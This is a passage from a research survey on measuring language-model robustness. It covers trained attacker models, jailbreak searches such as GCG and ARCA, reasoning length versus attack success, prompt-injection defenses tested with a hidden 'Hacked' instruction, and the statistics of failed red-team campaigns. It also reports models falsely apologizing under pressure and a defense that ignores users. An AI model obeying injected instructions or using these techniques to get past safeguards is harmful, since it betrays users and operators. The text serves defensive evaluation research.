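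They tested three tasks on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In the first, the model has just answered a factual question correctly, and a hit is a reply that apologizes for a mistake the model did not make. Qwen3-8B, for example, correctly named Novak Djokovic as the winner of the 2021 Australian Open, then changed its answer to another player after two angry messages. In the second task, a hit is a reply that ignores a preference the user mentioned earlier, such as a dislike of brown. The third uses the 574 AdvBench strings, but a judge decides whether the reply produces or endorses the content. The table gives averages over the five models.

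| Method | False apology | Ignored preference | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | 4.4% | 25.0% | not tested |
| Messages from an untrained investigator | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Offline | 10.4% | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| Online, one message | 41.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% |
| Online, two messages | 38.7% | 19.3% | 35.0% |

Huang and colleagues summarize the online results as 45, 19 and 77 percent, which match the better of the two online versions for each model. The investigator trained on the same cases it was tested on, so the rates measure how often a search succeeds, not how well its tricks work on new cases. Some tricks clearly carry over, since training on a single factual question still gave a rate of about 30 percent on the whole set.

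A second message did not reliably help, and with the harmful strings it cut the average success rate by more than half. The researchers suspect that more turns make it harder to tell which message earned the reward, and that the investigator starts out with a tendency to be direct. This is stronger evidence about the training method than about whether long conversations are safe.

They estimate that the online method needs a few thousand queries per task. The settings they list imply about 7,000 for the false apologies and about 18,000 for the harmful strings, or 32 per string. The offline method needed replies to 140,000 conversations for each attacked model, ten to a hundred times as much data as the online method. However, the same dataset works for every task, while the online method has to start again for each one. They estimate that the offline method could therefore need fewer queries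 overall for someone with more than about a hundred tasks. The main attraction of a fixed test set is that designing it takes no queries.

Fixed questions can miss failures, as the false apologies show. The questions came from MT-Bench-101, a benchmark released in February 2024. They still made Mistral-7B v0.3, an older-style model, apologize falsely in 20.6 percent of cases, but they never did so with Llama-3.1 8B or two of the three Qwen3 models, and they succeeded with the largest Qwen3 in only one case out of 73. Anyone who relied on the benchmark would have concluded that the problem was solved. However, the online search made the same Llama model apologize falsely in about half the cases. The newer models had stopped failing on the benchmark's messages, but a differently worded objection still worked.

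The results are more mixed for ignored preferences, where the fixed tests found more failures on average than the online search did. Their failure rate was 35 to 40 percent on the three smallest models but 5 percent on the two largest, where the online search reached 13 and 16 percent. The fixed set has only 20 conversations, so 5 percent is a single failure. Fixed tests do become less effective, but at different rates, and a search isn't always better.

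Huang and colleagues also measured the difference between scoring with a string rule and scoring with a judge. On Llama-3.1 8B, their online method scored 90.9 percent when they counted any reply that contained the target sentence, but 59.5 percent under the judge. Some replies quoted the sentence only to condemn it, which is close to what a developer would want. Requiring the output to be exactly the target sentence would exclude those replies, but it would also exclude replies that gave the sentence and then defended it.

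The researchers checked 345 of the judge's verdicts on harmful content by hand. About 10 percent of the replies it flagged were not hits, and it missed about 4 percent of the real ones. If those rates hold throughout, a reported hit rate of 77 percent would really be about 72 percent. The researchers used a stronger judge for the final evaluation than during training, so that the investigator could not simply reuse tricks that had worked on the weaker one.

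### Rarer behaviors and newer models

Online training needs some early successes to learn from. If a model shows a behavior once in ten thousand replies, nearly every prompt scores zero. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, a Transluce researcher describes taking replies from a second model that produces the behavior more readily. A formula then converts the results into the "propensity bound", a lower bound on how strongly the original model tends toward the behavior. According to Transluce's profile in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce used the bound to train investigators against open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with prompts that had to look realistic.

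Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, compared three ways of training an investigator against two more recent open models, Google's gemma-4-31b-it and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They measured success on prohibited requests not used in training, with one try each and a strict judge. The three methods' average success rates ranged from 54.3 to 62.8 percent on gpt-oss-120b and from 7.0 to 60.0 percent on the Gemma model. An evaluator who had tried only the worst method on Gemma would have thought the model far harder to attack than it was.

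## Harmless fixed answers: reasoning models and prompt injection

Burzyński and colleagues measured success on prohibited requests, so they needed such requests and a judge to read the replies. Evaluators can avoid both by choosing a harmless wrong answer as the target. If a user asks for 74 plus 98 and text the model was instructed to ignore makes it answer 42, the attack has clearly worked, and anyone can publish the result. Researchers have used such targets to test whether longer reasoning makes a model more resistant to attack, and whether training can stop it from following instructions hidden in a document.

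### Thinking time against attack size

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and companies often hide these steps from the user. The computation a model uses while responding is called inference-time compute. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether more inference-time compute makes hostile inputs less effective. They used two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and did not train them specifically against the attacks.

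Each prompt contained a math problem, a marked block of text and an instruction to ignore everything in the block. The attacker could write anything in the block except the marker that closes it. The problems were additions, multiplications and harder questions from a standard test set called MATH. The attacker wanted one of three wrong answers: 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. Only 42 is a target string in the strict sense, because the other two are rules that give a different string for each problem. They also require the model to solve the problem before it can alter the answer.

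In one attack, the block holds many worked examples that end in the kind of wrong answer the attacker wants, and the attacker's budget is the length of the block. In another, a second language model writes the block, and if it fails, the model receives a description of how it failed and tries again, up to 25 times, so the budget is the number of attempts.

The group plots most of these results on two axes. The model's thinking runs along the horizontal axis, the attacker's budget runs up the vertical axis, and color gives the attack success rate, which here means the share of sampled answers that meet the attacker's goal. The same information fits in a table. These numbers are invented:

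| Examples in the attack | 100 tokens of thinking | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 16 | 55% | 20% | 5% |
| 64 | 90% | 55% | 20% |

The attack succeeds less often as the model thinks longer (across each row) and more often as the attacker uses more examples (down each column). The diagonal from top left to bottom right stays at 20 percent, so each time the attacker uses four times as many examples, the model needs ten times as much thinking to keep the success rate the same. Success can therefore fall toward zero along every row even though the defender must increase thinking faster than the attacker increases examples. The operator also pays for the extra thinking on honest requests, while the attacker pays only for attacks.

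Zaremba and colleagues' main claim is that an attack of any fixed size becomes less likely to succeed as the model does more thinking. In the tests with many worked examples, the success rate tended to zero as thinking increased, on all three kinds of problem and for all three wrong answers. In some cases it rose before it fell. When the attacker wanted seven times the correct answer, for example, the attack failed when the model did very little thinking, probably because the model had too little computation to follow the attacker's instructions.

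The group also tried a task closer to real use. The model received a factual question and a web page containing the answer, along with one or more hidden instructions to output a single fixed word. More hidden instructions made the attack stronger, but with enough thinking the success rate fell to zero in most settings. An automatic grader checked whether the attack had worked and agreed perfectly with human graders, which would be hard to achieve with harmful requests.

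In a white-box test, the attacker put optimized vectors into the block instead of typed text. With several unrestricted vectors, the attack soon succeeded almost every time, as expected from the experiments in which a single vector determined hundreds of tokens. Against weaker versions of the attack, more thinking helped the models resist on nearly all the tasks. The models did worst when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

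### Where more thinking did not help

The results were much less clear for prohibited requests. When an attacking language model could reword the request after each failure, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to ambiguity, because the attacker often removed the harmful purpose from the request. An informative answer might then no longer break OpenAI's rules, but the grader still counted it as a successful attack. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the test weak evidence for or against resistance.

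Longer thinking did help somewhat in two other tests with prohibited content. In one, resistance to a fixed collection of 35 known attack techniques rose almost steadily with thinking time. In the other, 40 human testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but about 16 at each of the three levels between. The researchers also tried the successful prompts at levels they had not been written for. Of these reused prompts, 36 percent worked at the lowest level, 30 percent at the second and about 20 percent at each of the top three.

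The benefit of more thinking is also an average, and a model that thinks unusually long on one prompt may be more vulnerable to attack. At every setting but the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5 percent of cases with the most thinking than on cases with a typical amount. Some of these long chains of thought were unproductive loops, which an attacker might provoke on purpose. An attacker can also try to make the model think less. One such attack worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. To detect this kind of attack, an operator could watch for answers that come after suspiciously little thinking.

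An informal student replication on a later OpenAI model also found that more reasoning helped, but it is minor evidence beside the original experiments.

### When the attacker can read the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, studied the same question in 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the models' thinking directly, by cutting it off at a limit or adding a word that prompts the model to continue, and tried limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

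The researchers largely confirmed the OpenAI result when they scored only the final answer. In one test, they placed an unrelated, low-priority instruction in the data the model was processing. QwQ-32B ignored it about 35 percent of the time with the smallest thinking budget and about 75 percent with the largest. The prompts explicitly told the models to ignore other instructions in the data, and the researchers think longer thinking helped mainly by giving the models more opportunity to notice and apply that rule. More thinking made little difference for harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70 percent of them at every budget.

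The results reversed when they scored the reasoning itself and counted any unwanted content in it as a failure. R1-Qwen-14B then passed the hidden-instruction test about 90 percent of the time with 100 tokens of thinking and less than 20 percent with 16,000. The researchers explain this with a simple bound. If each token of reasoning has at least a probability $p$ of being an unwanted one, whatever came before it, the chance that at least one appears among $L$ tokens is

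$$\Pr[\text{at least one}] \ge 1-(1-p)^L$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000, this is about 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000.

Part of this result follows from the scoring, because adding text to a chain of reasoning can never remove a failure that it already contains. The harm from such a failure depends on the attacker's goal. If the model writes a password in reasoning that the attacker can read, the attacker has the password. But an attacker who wanted a certain word in the answer gains nothing if the model only mentions that instruction in its reasoning and then answers the user's question correctly. Wu and colleagues note that hiding the reasoning does not fully remove the danger, because some models call outside tools while they reason, and an attacker may find a way to extract the hidden text.

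The two studies therefore disagree less than the second one's title suggests. More thinking helps when the rule is clear, the model has been told which text to distrust, and only the final answer matters. It can hurt when the attacker can read the reasoning, or when the model acts before it has finished thinking. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation improved robustness more in models that were already fairly robust, and that differences in model size did not explain the pattern. It proposes that thinking helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. If so, the o1 results may not carry over to a model that starts with little resistance.

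### One word hidden in a document

Prompt injection tests use the same kind of harmless target, though not necessarily with a reasoning model. The evaluator gives the model a legitimate instruction and some data, such as a text to summarize, and hides another instruction in the data. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) tests its defense with a hidden instruction that asks for the word "Hacked." An attack succeeds if the reply begins with that word. This rule is looser than exact match, since anything may follow, but it excludes replies that only quote the hidden instruction while carrying out the real task.

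SecAlign trains the model to prefer an answer to the legitimate instruction over an answer to one inserted in the data. It uses DPO, the method that Li and colleagues used to train their investigator. To make the training examples, Chen's group took ordinary instructions with their data and inserted a second, unrelated instruction into the data. For example, if the task is to write a program that checks for prime numbers, and the data also contains a question about whether dinosaurs exist, the model learns to prefer the program to the answer about dinosaurs. Both answers come from the original dataset, so nobody has to write new ones.

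An earlier defense, StruQ, trained the model only to produce the right answer. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model has so many possible outputs that making the right one more likely does little to make a particular wrong one less likely. They therefore argue that training should also explicitly reduce the probability of the wrong answer.

They tested the defense on 208 samples from AlpacaFarm, a set of general-purpose instructions. The fixed injections were hand-written templates. The optimized injections came from three search methods with white-box access, including GCG. The searches were run against each model after its defensive training, and none of their injections had appeared in that training. The table gives the success rate of the most effective attack of each type.

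| Model | Fixed, no defense | Fixed, SecAlign | Optimized, no defense | Optimized, StruQ | Optimized, SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 59% | 0% | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 51% | 0% | 97% | 45% | 8% |
| Llama-7B | 75% | 0% | 97% | 60% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 0% | 95% | 41% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B | 90% | 0% | 98% | 43% | 9% |

These reductions are large. StruQ's results show why evaluators need optimized attacks. It had reduced the success rate of fixed injections to 4 percent or less on all five models, so a test with templates alone would have made the two defenses look almost equally good. Where SecAlign allowed no successes in 208 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.4 percent. An attacker who tried every method on each sample might also do better than the best single method.

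The choice of harmless target word affects the result. On one undefended model, the best fixed injection succeeded 75 percent of the time with "Hacked" and 88 percent with "Serendipity." The model may associate "Hacked" with attacks, in which case the usual test slightly understates how easily hidden text can control it. With SecAlign, the rate was zero for both words.

Results were less reassuring in a different test, where the researchers told the model to rewrite a sentence more clearly and the sentence was itself a command. A model that distinguishes instructions from data should rewrite the command, not obey it. In the first 50 cases, the undefended Llama model rewrote the command 16 percent of the time and the SecAlign version 52 percent. The SecAlign version never printed "Hacked" in response to a fixed injection, but it still mishandled about half of these sentences.

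### A defense that ignores the user

A model can also resist injections by doing very little. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), which shares authors with SecAlign, found that SecAlign made larger models much less useful as agents (programs that use tools to carry out a user's task). SecAlign's training always placed the hidden instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in an agent's input is often the user's own request.

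The group showed the effect on a 70-billion-parameter Llama with AgentDojo, a test of tool use. The undefended model completed 59.8 percent of the tasks, and hidden instructions succeeded 14.7 percent of the time. After training with injections only at the end of the data, the attacks never succeeded, but the model completed only 15.5 percent of the tasks, often because it returned an empty reply. When the researchers put about half of the training injections at the beginning, the model completed 84.5 percent of the tasks and the attacks succeeded 1.9 percent of the time.

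When this change was combined with training on answers the model wrote itself, the attack rate on the AlpacaFarm samples fell from 95.7 percent without a defense to 0.5 percent. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) also describes SecAlign as robust to almost all injections generated with GCG, but the paper's purpose is to break such defenses with attacks designed around the model's architecture, a form of adaptive search.

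### Wrong answers that look almost right

"Hacked" is an odd reply to a request for a summary, so a real attacker might prefer something less conspicuous, such as a recommendation for Product 3 when the best choice is Product 1. In *LOCALALIGN*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that such goals are harder to resist because the wrong answer has the same form as the right one and fits the same context. Defenses like SecAlign train against unrelated goals, so the model may learn to reject only answers that are obviously out of place.

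In LocalAlign's example, the user asks whether a forecast is for a sunny or a cloudy day and wants "true" or "false" as the answer. The correct answer is "true." An older training example might contain a hidden multiplication problem whose answer is 98. LocalAlign instead has a language model write a hidden instruction about the same forecast, such as asking whether it suggests rain, whose answer is "false." The model being trained then learns to prefer "true" over "false." It goes through Meta-SecAlign training before this stage so it already has some tendency to follow the user.

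The training also gives more weight to close calls. For each example, the software computes the margin

$$m = \log p(y_{\text{correct}} \mid x) - \log p(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the input with the hidden instruction and $y_{\text{target}}$ is the answer to that instruction. A small margin means that the model finds the wrong answer nearly as likely as the right one. The software compares each margin with the others in its batch and raises the weight in the DPO formula when the margin is small, by a factor of at most about 2.7.

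Gong and colleagues first ran the usual "Hacked" test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same success rule as before.

| Defense | Fixed injections | GCG | GCG adapted to the defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 26.9% | 92.3% |
| StruQ | 9.1% | 16.3% | 11.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 1.4% | 0% | 2.4% |
| LocalAlign | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |

Meta-SecAlign left little room for improvement here. The percentages fit a set of 208 samples, so the fall from 2.4 to 0.5 percent is from five successes to one. The middle column is weak evidence for any of the defenses, because ordinary GCG did much worse than hand-written templates even on the undefended model.

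The differences were larger on six datasets that the defenses had not been trained on. The next table gives success rates for fixed injections on the same Llama model. The last column is for a version of LocalAlign trained on the older, unrelated goals.

| Dataset | No defense | Meta-SecAlign | LocalAlign | LocalAlign, unrelated goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions over several documents) | 74.0% | 44.0% | 8.0% | 24.0% |
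| Qasper (questions about scientific papers) | 83.0% | 45.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| InjecAgent (tool use) | 81.1% | 13.5% | 0% | 21.5% |
| SEP (separating instructions from data) | 91.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.4% | 8.2% | 0% | 14.1% |
| Open-Prompt (replacing the user's task) | 87.5% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |

A defense that almost always stops a model from printing "Hacked" can thus fail on nearly half the cases in another dataset. The last column is good evidence that training on related goals produces a better defense, but weaker evidence that related goals are harder to resist, because the datasets also differ in length, format and task. Removing the preliminary training or the extra weight for close calls also raised the rates on HotpotQA and Qasper, to between 14 and 20 percent.

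For direct evidence, the researchers measured how much the attacker's answer differed from the correct one in about 6,100 cases, and compared this distance with the log-probability the model gave the attacker's answer. More similar answers tended to be more likely, but the correlation was only −0.22, so distance accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. A cleaner experiment would change the goal while keeping the document and the wording of the injection fixed.

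LocalAlign can also reduce a model's abilities, and comparing it only with Meta-SecAlign understates the loss. It scores at most about two points below Meta-SecAlign on each of five tests of general ability, but on one test of instruction following, Llama scored 73.9 percent with LocalAlign and 80.3 percent without a defense. LocalAlign also remains vulnerable to a stronger attack, in which the researchers trained a language model to write injections using the defended model's replies as feedback. Averaged over HotpotQA and Qasper, these attacks succeeded 25.5 percent of the time against LocalAlign, 65.0 percent against Meta-SecAlign, and 97.0 percent without a defense.

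### What a harmless target leaves out

Any chatbot will print "Hacked" if its user asks, so the hidden instruction is close to the "repeat after me" prompt that made some earlier results uninteresting. The injection test is informative because the instruction comes from the text the model is working on, so the test measures whether the model mistakes that text for a request from its user.

Refusal training doesn't teach a model to avoid harmless fixed answers. The two Instruct models in the SecAlign table had already gone through their developers' alignment training, and the optimized injections still succeeded 89 and 97 percent of the time. Conversely, Chen and colleagues say that SecAlign can't defend against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and asks for something forbidden. A model that follows the user perfectly could write a forbidden sentence because the user asked for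 it. A high success rate on the fixed-word test also doesn't prove that hidden text could extract a forbidden sentence, since refusal training might stop the model even when it mistakes the hidden text for the user's request.

Forcing a model to output a harmless word is still a reasonable stand-in for many real attacks on agents, which request ordinary actions such as forwarding an email or recommending a product. No developer would train a model to refuse these actions, and they become harmful only when an attacker requests them.

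An attacker who controls a document can also get a chosen wrong answer by putting false information in it, without giving any instruction. Gong and colleagues tested this on three sets of questions with falsehoods planted in the source documents. The attacks succeeded 60.0 percent of the time without a defense, 57.6 percent with Meta-SecAlign and 52.6 percent with LocalAlign. The model is already following its user's instructions in these attacks, so recognizing whose instructions to follow does not help it identify the false information.

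## What a failed search shows

The StruQ defense looked strong against hand-written injections but much weaker against optimized ones, so a low success rate can reflect a weak attack. A failed search for a fixed output has the same problem. It may mean that no permitted input produces the output, or that the search was too weak or stopped too early. A single success does prove that the output is reachable, and anyone with the model can check it by running the prompt again.

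An evaluator can rarely prove that no working input exists. They can more easily measure how often the search misses a working input, by testing the search on outputs they already know how to produce.

### Cases with a known solution

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues did this in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (June 2023). They began with an ordinary attack test, in which the search could use up to 30 tokens in the user's message to produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The formatting that opens the model's turn came after those tokens, so the attacker never controlled the text directly before the reply. They searched with GBDA and with ARCA, which Jones, Dragan and colleagues had developed for their audit of GPT-2. Against Vicuna, ARCA succeeded 6 percent of the time when its tokens came before the user's question and 8 percent when they came after it. GBDA succeeded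 at most 1 percent of the time.

Either Vicuna's training had made it robust, or the searches were poor. To find out which, the group built test cases backward from the answer:

1. Take a short piece of text from Wikipedia, such as the word "Barack."
2. Put many different token sequences in front of it and record what GPT-2 produces next. Use every sequence of the chosen length, or a million random ones if there are too many.
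3. Choose an output that hardly ever occurs. "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack," but if the text in front is "The first name [", the model will probably close the bracket.
4. Give the search method the text and the rare output, and ask it for any sequence that produces that output.

Step 2 has already found a solution, so every failure in step 4 means the search missed a solution that exists. The researchers chose outputs with a probability of one in a million. They made eight sets of cases, in which the attacker controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, and also let the search methods use more tokens than the known solution had.

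| Tokens allowed, compared with the known solution | Cases solved by ARCA | Cases solved by GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

ARCA missed nearly nine out of ten solutions, and more than two thirds even with ten times the tokens. If "one in a million" refers to random sequences, a million independent random guesses would solve about 63 percent of the cases, more than either method did.

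At these pass rates, a failure by ARCA is weak evidence that a target is unreachable. If 100 targets were reachable and 100 were not, a search that found 11 percent of the reachable ones would fail on the other 89 and on all 100 unreachable ones. Of those 189 failures, 53 percent would be on unreachable targets, hardly more than the 50 percent we started with. A search that found 95 percent of the reachable targets would fail 105 times, and 95 percent of those failures would be on unreachable targets.

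That calculation assumes the pass rate carries over from the test cases to the real targets. Carlini and colleagues used only GPT-2 and harmless outputs, because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much computation. They argue that GPT-2 is easier to attack than a chatbot with safety training, so a method that fails on GPT-2 is unlikely to do better elsewhere. Passing the test would prove less, because brute force can only supply outputs that random text sometimes produces. A search could find inputs for all of those outputs yet fail on a forbidden sentence that very few inputs produce. The group therefore treats its test as a minimum requirement for a reliable attack. Li and colleagues' test with known prompts follows the same logic but uses ordinary web passages instead of brute force.

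The researchers also attacked three open models that accept images and forced toxic output every time. Pixel values are nearly continuous, so searching over them avoids the difficulty of choosing tokens. They conjectured that a better text search might do the same to chatbots that read only text.

About a month later, GCG made Vicuna produce 88 of 100 forbidden sentences. The attacker controlled the whole user message, which made the task easier, but the targets were whole sentences instead of one to three tokens. The low success rates in June were evidently due more to weak search methods than to the model's resistance.

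### Fixed tests and adaptive search

A fixed list of old attacks is an especially weak search because the attacks don't adapt to the defense. Such lists are easy to run and let evaluators give every model the same test. But a defense can do well on a list because its developers had similar attacks in mind. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reports that attack success against some defenses rose from about 1 percent on fixed tests to over 95 percent under adaptive search.

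Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested defenses for agents that operate websites. The attacker knew how each defense worked but had no access to its weights, and could use the defense's responses to revise an attack for up to ten rounds. They tested 10 defense setups for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's elements. The attacks achieved their final goal about 92 percent of the time on average with both kinds of agent, even though ten rounds is a small search budget.

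A defense that survives an adaptive search has passed a harder test, but the result depends on the skill of the team doing the search. A less skilled team will report a lower success rate, which makes the defense look better.

### What zero successes prove

Suppose an evaluator makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt had a chance $p$ of success, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

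$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If the true rate were above about 1 percent, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95 percent of the time. The "rule of three" approximates this upper bound on the rate by dividing 3 by the number of trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the exact formula to AdvBench's 520 harmful requests and gets a bound of 0.57 percent if none succeeds. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a success, more trials than any of the eight test sets in Kaur's review contains.

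A bound of 1 percent sounds reassuring until someone makes many attempts. If each has a 0.1 percent chance, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

The table sets the two calculations side by side.

| True chance per attempt | Chance that a 300-trial test finds nothing | At least one success in 100 attempts | In 1,000 | In 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
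| 1% | 5% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A model that fails 0.1 percent of the time will pass the 300-trial test three times out of four, but an attacker with 1,000 attempts will probably succeed against it.

Both calculations assume independent attempts, but test prompts often come in families of near-copies. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of trials by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average family size and $\rho$ is the correlation within a family. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, which raises the upper bound to roughly 1.9 percent.

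The 63 percent figure also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that one target in a thousand always works and the rest never do. The average success rate is still 0.1 percent, but 1,000 attempts at one randomly chosen target have only a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding at least once, because repeating an attempt on the same target never changes the result. An attacker who picks a new random target each time still has a 63 percent chance. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the chance of success as varying between targets according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1.

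### An opponent who learns from each reply

Neither calculation covers an attacker who uses one reply to improve the next attempt. Suppose a random 20-token prompt has one chance in ten billion of producing a certain sentence. An attacker who tried 256,000 random prompts per search would succeed in about one search in 39,000. GCG tests the same number of prompts per sentence, but it starts each round from the best prompt of the previous round, so its chance of success rises as the search goes on. An attacker with black-box access can also improve by reading why a request failed and rewording it. An evaluator who measures the chance per attempt with a fixed list of prompts therefore learns little about this attacker's chance on the hundredth attempt.

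The number of trials changes too. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial has to start over with a different person or random seed and use nothing learned in the first. By the formula above, one failed campaign gives an upper bound of 95 percent, which tells us almost nothing. Five failed campaigns lower the bound to 45 percent and ten lower it to 26 percent, but getting below 5 percent takes 59. The bound applies only to campaigns of the same kind, with the same skill and budget.

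These bounds don't account for what the evaluator knows about the quality of the campaign. Kaur therefore recommends a positive control, running the same procedure against a model known to be vulnerable. This extends the idea behind Carlini's test cases from single outputs to whole models. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A single failure is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to give equally strong evidence about a behavior with a rate of 0.1 percent. But a high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a procedure a good test. If the campaign also succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable models, a failure would be only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one.

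### Forecasting rare outputs

A service may be tested on a thousand queries and then answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from such a test how bad the worst query would be in a much larger set. Most of the group works at Anthropic, and the first author, Erik Jones, also led the 2023 audit of GPT-2.

For each test query, they measure the probability that it elicits the unwanted output. When that output is a fixed string, this is the same $p(y \mid x)$ that a search tries to increase, and one run of the model can compute it. A query that would fail in any ordinary test may still have a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the output, which a count of successes would record as zero.

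Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. For large $n$, the method assumes that

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-c}$$

where $C$ and $c$ are positive constants. The researchers estimate them from the ten queries with the highest probabilities and then extend the curve. The assumption comes partly from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest of many random values behaves.

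Here is an example with invented numbers. In a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the output, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Between these two points, $-\ln Q$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, one query in 10,000 will have at least a 0.2 percent chance, and one in 100,000 at least a 1.7 percent chance. So a developer could predict a serious weakness from a test in which no attack succeeded.

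The group tested this on two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, using questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, each with one fixed target sentence. Another model wrote 100,000 queries per question. The group used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict the highest probability of the target sentence among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4, or about 250, for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. To produce an average of 1.7, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average. The method is therefore usually accurate, but some of its errors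 are large enough to make the forecast useless. It underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of $n$ queries would produce the target, if the model answered each query once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

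This is the repeated-attempt formula with a separate chance $p_i$ for each query. Its estimates were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. The total risk could be high even when no single query had a high chance of success.

In a smaller test, any reply containing a certain keyword counted as a success, so the group had to sample many replies to each query. The forecast probability of success for the worst query was off by 0.17 on average. Forecasts of whether that query would succeed more than half the time were right in 75 percent of cases.

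The largest of these experiments covered a few hundred thousand queries, far fewer than a popular service handles. The forecasts also depend on future queries resembling the test queries. The simulated attackers wrote their queries in advance and did not adapt them, though the researchers acknowledge that real attackers may. An adaptive search can find a prompt far more effective than any in a large random sample, but it can also find behaviors so rare that they would never come up in practice. Forecasts are therefore better for predicting what happens in ordinary traffic, while adaptive searches better show what a determined attacker could do.

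### Templates and system prompts

A success rate can also change when the requests and the attack stay the same. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) sent AdvBench's 520 harmful requests to seven open models and switched parts of the surrounding text on and off. These parts included a system prompt, which for most of the models contained instructions to be cautious and harmless, and a template, a fixed sentence in the user's message about how to begin the answer. A judge model rated each reply from 1 to 5, and ratings of 3 or more counted as successes. The table gives the success rates of one fixed attack on the six models with complete results.

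| Model | System prompt and template | Template only | System prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.1% | 31.2% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Zephyr-7B, trained with DPO | 11.7% | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, trained on sample answers | 96.2% | 92.9% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, trained with DPO | 8.3% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Mistral-7B, trained on sample answers | 84.8% | 84.0% | 0% |

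(The paper prints the values of 0.5 and 0.7 percent as fractions. They can't be percentages, because one success in 520 is already 0.2 percent.)

All six models look almost perfectly safe when the attack omits the template, but with the template it succeeds between 1.5 and 96.2 percent of the time, depending on the model. An evaluator who tested only the version without the template would have seen no difference between Llama 3 and the Zephyr model trained on sample answers.

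There is also no standard correction for these effects. Removing the system prompt roughly doubled one attack's success rate on the Mistral model trained with DPO but cut another's from 15 to 8 percent. Removing the template from the second attack raised its success rate on the DPO version of Zephyr from 19 to 33 percent. Results also varied under the same setup. With the system prompt, template and attack all in place, the success rate on Llama 2 was 22.1, 23.1 and 24.2 percent in three comparisons. Random sampling is a likely cause, since Llama 2 ran at a temperature of 0.6.

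### What makes two success rates comparable

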